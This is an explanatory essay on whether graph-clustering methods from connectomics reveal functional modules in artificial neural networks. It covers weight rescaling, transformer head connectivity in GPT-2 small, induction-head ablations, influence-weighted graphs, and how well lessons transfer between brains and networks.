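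| Effective connections | Vary with the animal's state | Can vary with every input | Less informative |
| Jobs per node | Sometimes several | Often several unrelated ones | Less informative |
| Strengths and signs | Mostly inferred | Known exactly | More informative |
| Signals outside the wiring | Peptides and other molecules | None | More informative |
| Recording and intervention | Partial | Complete | More informative |
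| Copies to compare | A few animals | As many as researchers train | More informative |

### Different weights, same output

Many artificial networks use ReLU units, which pass on their total input if it is positive and otherwise output 0. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 5. An input of 3 gives the unit an activity of 6 and adds 30 to the output. Doubling the incoming weight to 4 and halving the outgoing weight to 2.5 raises the activity to 12, but the unit still adds 30 to the output. A negative input adds 0 with either pair of weights.

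The modules can change even when the output does not. Suppose the incoming edge comes from group A, the outgoing edge leads to group B, and the edges among the other units in each group have a total strength of 20. The n-cut, which is lower when groups are better separated, now favours a different group.

| | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Edge to group A | 2 | 4 |
| Edge to group B | 5 | 2.5 |
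| Output for an input of 3 | 30 | 30 |
| n-cut with the unit in A | 0.213 | 0.108 |
| n-cut with the unit in B | 0.086 | 0.173 |

Filan and colleagues dealt with this problem when they trained networks to be more clusterable, because training could have improved the score just by rescaling units. After every training step, they rescaled each hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) summed to 2, and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. In the example, both versions then have an incoming weight of 1.41 and an outgoing weight of 7.07, so the unit joins B. But Filan and colleagues chose 2 because it helps training, not because of anything the unit does. If the squares had to sum to 16, both versions would become the rescaled one, and the unit would join A.

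Normalising therefore makes the graph reproducible but doesn't establish which grouping is right. Synapse counts are less arbitrary, but brain researchers also choose a scale. Pedigo and colleagues, for example, measured a connection by its share of the receiving neuron's input. For artificial networks, it would be sensible to try several normalisations and trust only the modules that appear under all of them.

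### No cost for long connections

Most artificial units have no physical position, so there is no pressure to place connected units close together. This removes one reason to expect modules, but also a major reason to doubt the ones that are found. In the cortex, distance alone can produce clusters with no real boundaries, but it cannot explain clusters of weights among units that have no position.

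Researchers can penalize connections in artificial networks. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) cites research in which a wiring penalty improved sparse networks and encouraged modules for particular tasks. However, a penalty based on distance would produce clusters of neighbouring units whatever those units did. Brain networks have the same problem, so both would need null models that preserve distance.

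### Dense weights

In the adult fly's brain, only about 0.015% of possible connections between neurons have five or more synapses. In an ordinary artificial network, each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so modules can be distinguished only by the strength of their connections. The same is nearly true of the map of mouse cortical areas.

The usual reason for deleting weak edges from a brain map does not apply to a weight graph. Many weak connections in a fly map are probably detection errors, whereas a small weight is the value that training produced. Small weights can also add up. If every input unit has an activity of 1, a thousand weights of 0.01 contribute as much as a single weight of 10. However, researchers can run the network without the deleted weights and see what changes, which nobody can do with a connectome alone.

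Forcing most weights to zero during training means none have to be deleted afterwards, but Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. To study ordinary models, they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. These results are preliminary, and a module in the sparse model is evidence about the dense one only if the translation is accurate.

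### One shared channel

Most current language models are transformers. Their parts, including attention heads and ordinary units, communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that every part can read from and add to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, the list has 768 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word). No single weight joins a head in layer 1 to a head in layer 5, so researchers have to calculate the edge between them.

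Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well what one part writes matches what another part reads:

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}.$$

Here $W$ is the writer's table of weights, $R$ is the reader's, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a writer adds 3 to one number in the stream and 4 to another, and a reader multiplies those numbers by 4 and 3, then $C$ is 24/25 = 0.96. If the reader multiplies them by 4 and −3 instead, $C$ is 0, even though the writer and reader still use the same two numbers in the stream. Because the formula divides by the size of each table, rescaling either one leaves $C$ unchanged.

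Each pair of heads in GPT-2 small has three possible connections, because a head reads the stream to determine what to look for, where to find it and what to copy. On average, 47% of pairs scored well above chance, too many to give a useful graph. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, much as brain researchers compare connections of similar length. That left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections, and the Louvain method divided the resulting graph into five modules.

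One module of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, which help the model repeat earlier text by finding a previous occurrence of the current token and copying what followed. Wang showed the model the same 128 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much better it predicted the second copy. Freezing all 30 heads at their average output removed 94.7% of this improvement. Freezing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%, and freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the module typically removed 1.9%.

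This is stronger evidence for modules than most of the clustering studies offer, because the partition came from weights alone and an intervention confirmed that the module mattered. But Wang chose this module because it contained heads of known function, so the test does not show that a module can reveal an unknown function. Wang also did not compare the module with a plain list of connections. Freezing the five induction heads and the 25 heads most strongly connected to them would show whether the module's boundary adds anything.

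### Connections that change with the input

Wang's map shows which connections the weights allow, but not which ones the model uses on a particular text. An attention head gives a score to the current token and each earlier one, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and copies information from each token in proportion to its share. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. With another text, the scores may be reversed, and the head then copies mostly from the other token, although no weight has changed.

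Similarly, in the worm, stimulating one neuron can affect another on one trial and not on the next. In both cases, a fixed graph is at best an average or a list of possible interactions. This is easier to study in artificial networks, because researchers can compute which connections are active for every input and check whether the same modules recur.

### Several jobs in one part

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simpler components, trained so that the model would need only a few for any given input. They tested whether the other components were unneeded by searching for the combinations of them whose removal would do the most damage.

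One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. The team traced this behaviour to a pair of components that each extend across several heads. Removing one of the two sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. The same component also interacts with a third, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words, to direct attention back to the last such token. Several heads therefore share one behaviour, and each can take part in others, which a partition cannot represent because it puts each head in exactly one module. Partitioning individual weights has the same problem, since a weight can take part in many circuits, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* points out.

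Some large fly neurons have semi-independent branches, which raise a similar difficulty, but those branches are visible in the images. The components of an artificial network depend on the method used to find them, so researchers also have to show that the choice of method does not determine the modules.

### Weighting edges by influence

A large weight matters little if the unit behind it is rarely active. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, therefore measured how strongly one part affects another on real inputs. If $f_j$ is the activity of part $j$, its influence on part $i$ in the next layer for input $x$ is

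$$A_{ij}(x)=f_j(x)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z=\alpha f(x)}d\alpha,$$

where $F_i$ gives the activity of part $i$ as a function of the activities $z$ in the layer before. The integral averages how sensitive $i$ is to $j$ while all the activities rise together from 0 to their actual values. For a simple linear connection, the result is just the weight times the activity. A weight of 5 from a unit with an activity of 0.1 has an influence of 0.5, while a weight of 1 from a unit with an activity of 4 has an influence of 4.

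In the ReLU example, the unit's influence on the output is 30 with either set of weights, but the input's influence on the unit doubles from 6 to 12 because the unit's activity doubles. The team therefore replaced the units with combinations of units, dropped the combinations that had no effect on the next layer, and scaled the rest by how much they affected it. They took the root mean square of each influence over many inputs, then clustered the resulting graph with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain.

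They tested the method on small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Researchers already knew that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good partition should separate the frequencies. Of five networks trained from different random starts, the simplest had modules that mostly separated the frequencies, after the team adjusted the setting that controls module size. The other four gave less clear results, and the team concluded that the method was not reliable. In GPT-2 small, removing 80% to 95% of the interactions caused what they call a relatively large rise in prediction error, and the graph was still too dense to interpret.

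Measuring influence over every route, as the worm experiments did, can merge groups that are separate in the wiring. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues avoided this by measuring influence only between neighbouring layers of their graph. But their graph, like the worm's, depends on the conditions of measurement, so testing the same network on different inputs could reveal different modules.

These remedies also discard the signs of the weights, which neuroscientists would like to have. The root mean square removes them, as do the absolute weights that Filan and colleagues used and the sizes in Wang's formula. A graph without signs could not show the paired excitation and inhibition that coordinate the fly's legs.

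### Complete data and repeatable experiments

Chris Olah, a researcher who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, listed the advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers know every weight, can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, and can switch off any unit or edit any connection. They can also all study the same network. Some networks reuse the same weights at many positions in an image, which greatly reduces the number of different units. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 different units in the early layers of one image-recognition network.

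These advantages rule out several explanations for a failed partition. No peptide carries a signal that bypasses the weights, and no unmeasured property can reverse a conclusion, as the mix of active Kenyon cells did in Liu's model of the fly. Even so, a weight graph can omit known parts of the network, as Filan and colleagues' graphs omit the biases. A weight's sign is also not always enough to determine the sign of its effect. The 2026 study of the four-layer model had to use recorded activity to determine whether a pair of components increased or reduced attention.

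Easy interventions can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that later parts of a network can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head. They compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing normally when researchers suddenly silence a particular brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. Removing units one at a time can therefore miss functions that several units share.

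The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, which is too many to test. Modules could be most useful for choosing which few subsets to test.

Being able to retrain a network and check whether the same clusters form again is probably the most underused advantage of weight graphs. Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each of their smaller networks, but they compared the clusters with random groups of units, not with the clusters in the other copies. There is no reason to expect unit 17 in one copy to correspond to unit 17 in another, so researchers would first have to match units by their connections or responses, much as fly researchers match cell types between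 brains.

Evidence so far suggests that fine details will vary between trained copies of a network. Hu and colleagues cite results in which individual features differed between training runs, but the broader sets of directions they occupied were reproducible. *FlyHack* (2026) found that the circuits identified in a model built on the fly's visual wiring also varied between trained copies. A module that recurs across many copies would be a much better candidate for a working part than one found in a single network.

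### Do the brain's lessons carry over?

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that neuroscientists should test their tools on artificial networks, because these networks roughly resemble biological ones and the tools have had little testing. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes using neuroscience methods to understand artificial networks, combining analyses of behaviour, connections and the activity of single units and whole populations. Béna and Goodman suggest that their toy networks pose a problem for connectomics, where researchers assume that wiring constrains function well.

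Others think the differences matter more. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* notes that brains have fairly consistent specialised regions, more complex neurons and sparser connections, which might make them easier to divide into parts. But the advantages Olah describes are reasons to expect progress on artificial networks even where neuroscience is stuck. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of a neuroscience conference, Olah argued there that if researchers can't understand language models, they probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee agreed about the technical advantages but objected that many neuroscientists study brains to understand animals, not intelligence in general.

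Lessons about method seem to transfer best from connectomes to artificial networks. Near-ties between partitions, the resolution limit and the loss of individual connections come from the mathematics of clustering, so they affect any graph. Lessons about why modules exist transfer much less well, because artificial networks do not have to save wire. Failures to cluster artificial networks are also only partial evidence about brains, since dense weights and shared channels make artificial networks harder to cluster.

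Researchers could separate these effects by making an artificial network's data gradually more like a connectome. They could take one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, which have known circuits for some tasks, and hide the signs of its weights, then their exact strengths, then a fifth of the connections. If the modules matched the circuits at the start and stopped matching after one of these steps, that would show which missing measurement matters most in a real connectome. If they never matched, better brain maps alone would be unlikely to help.
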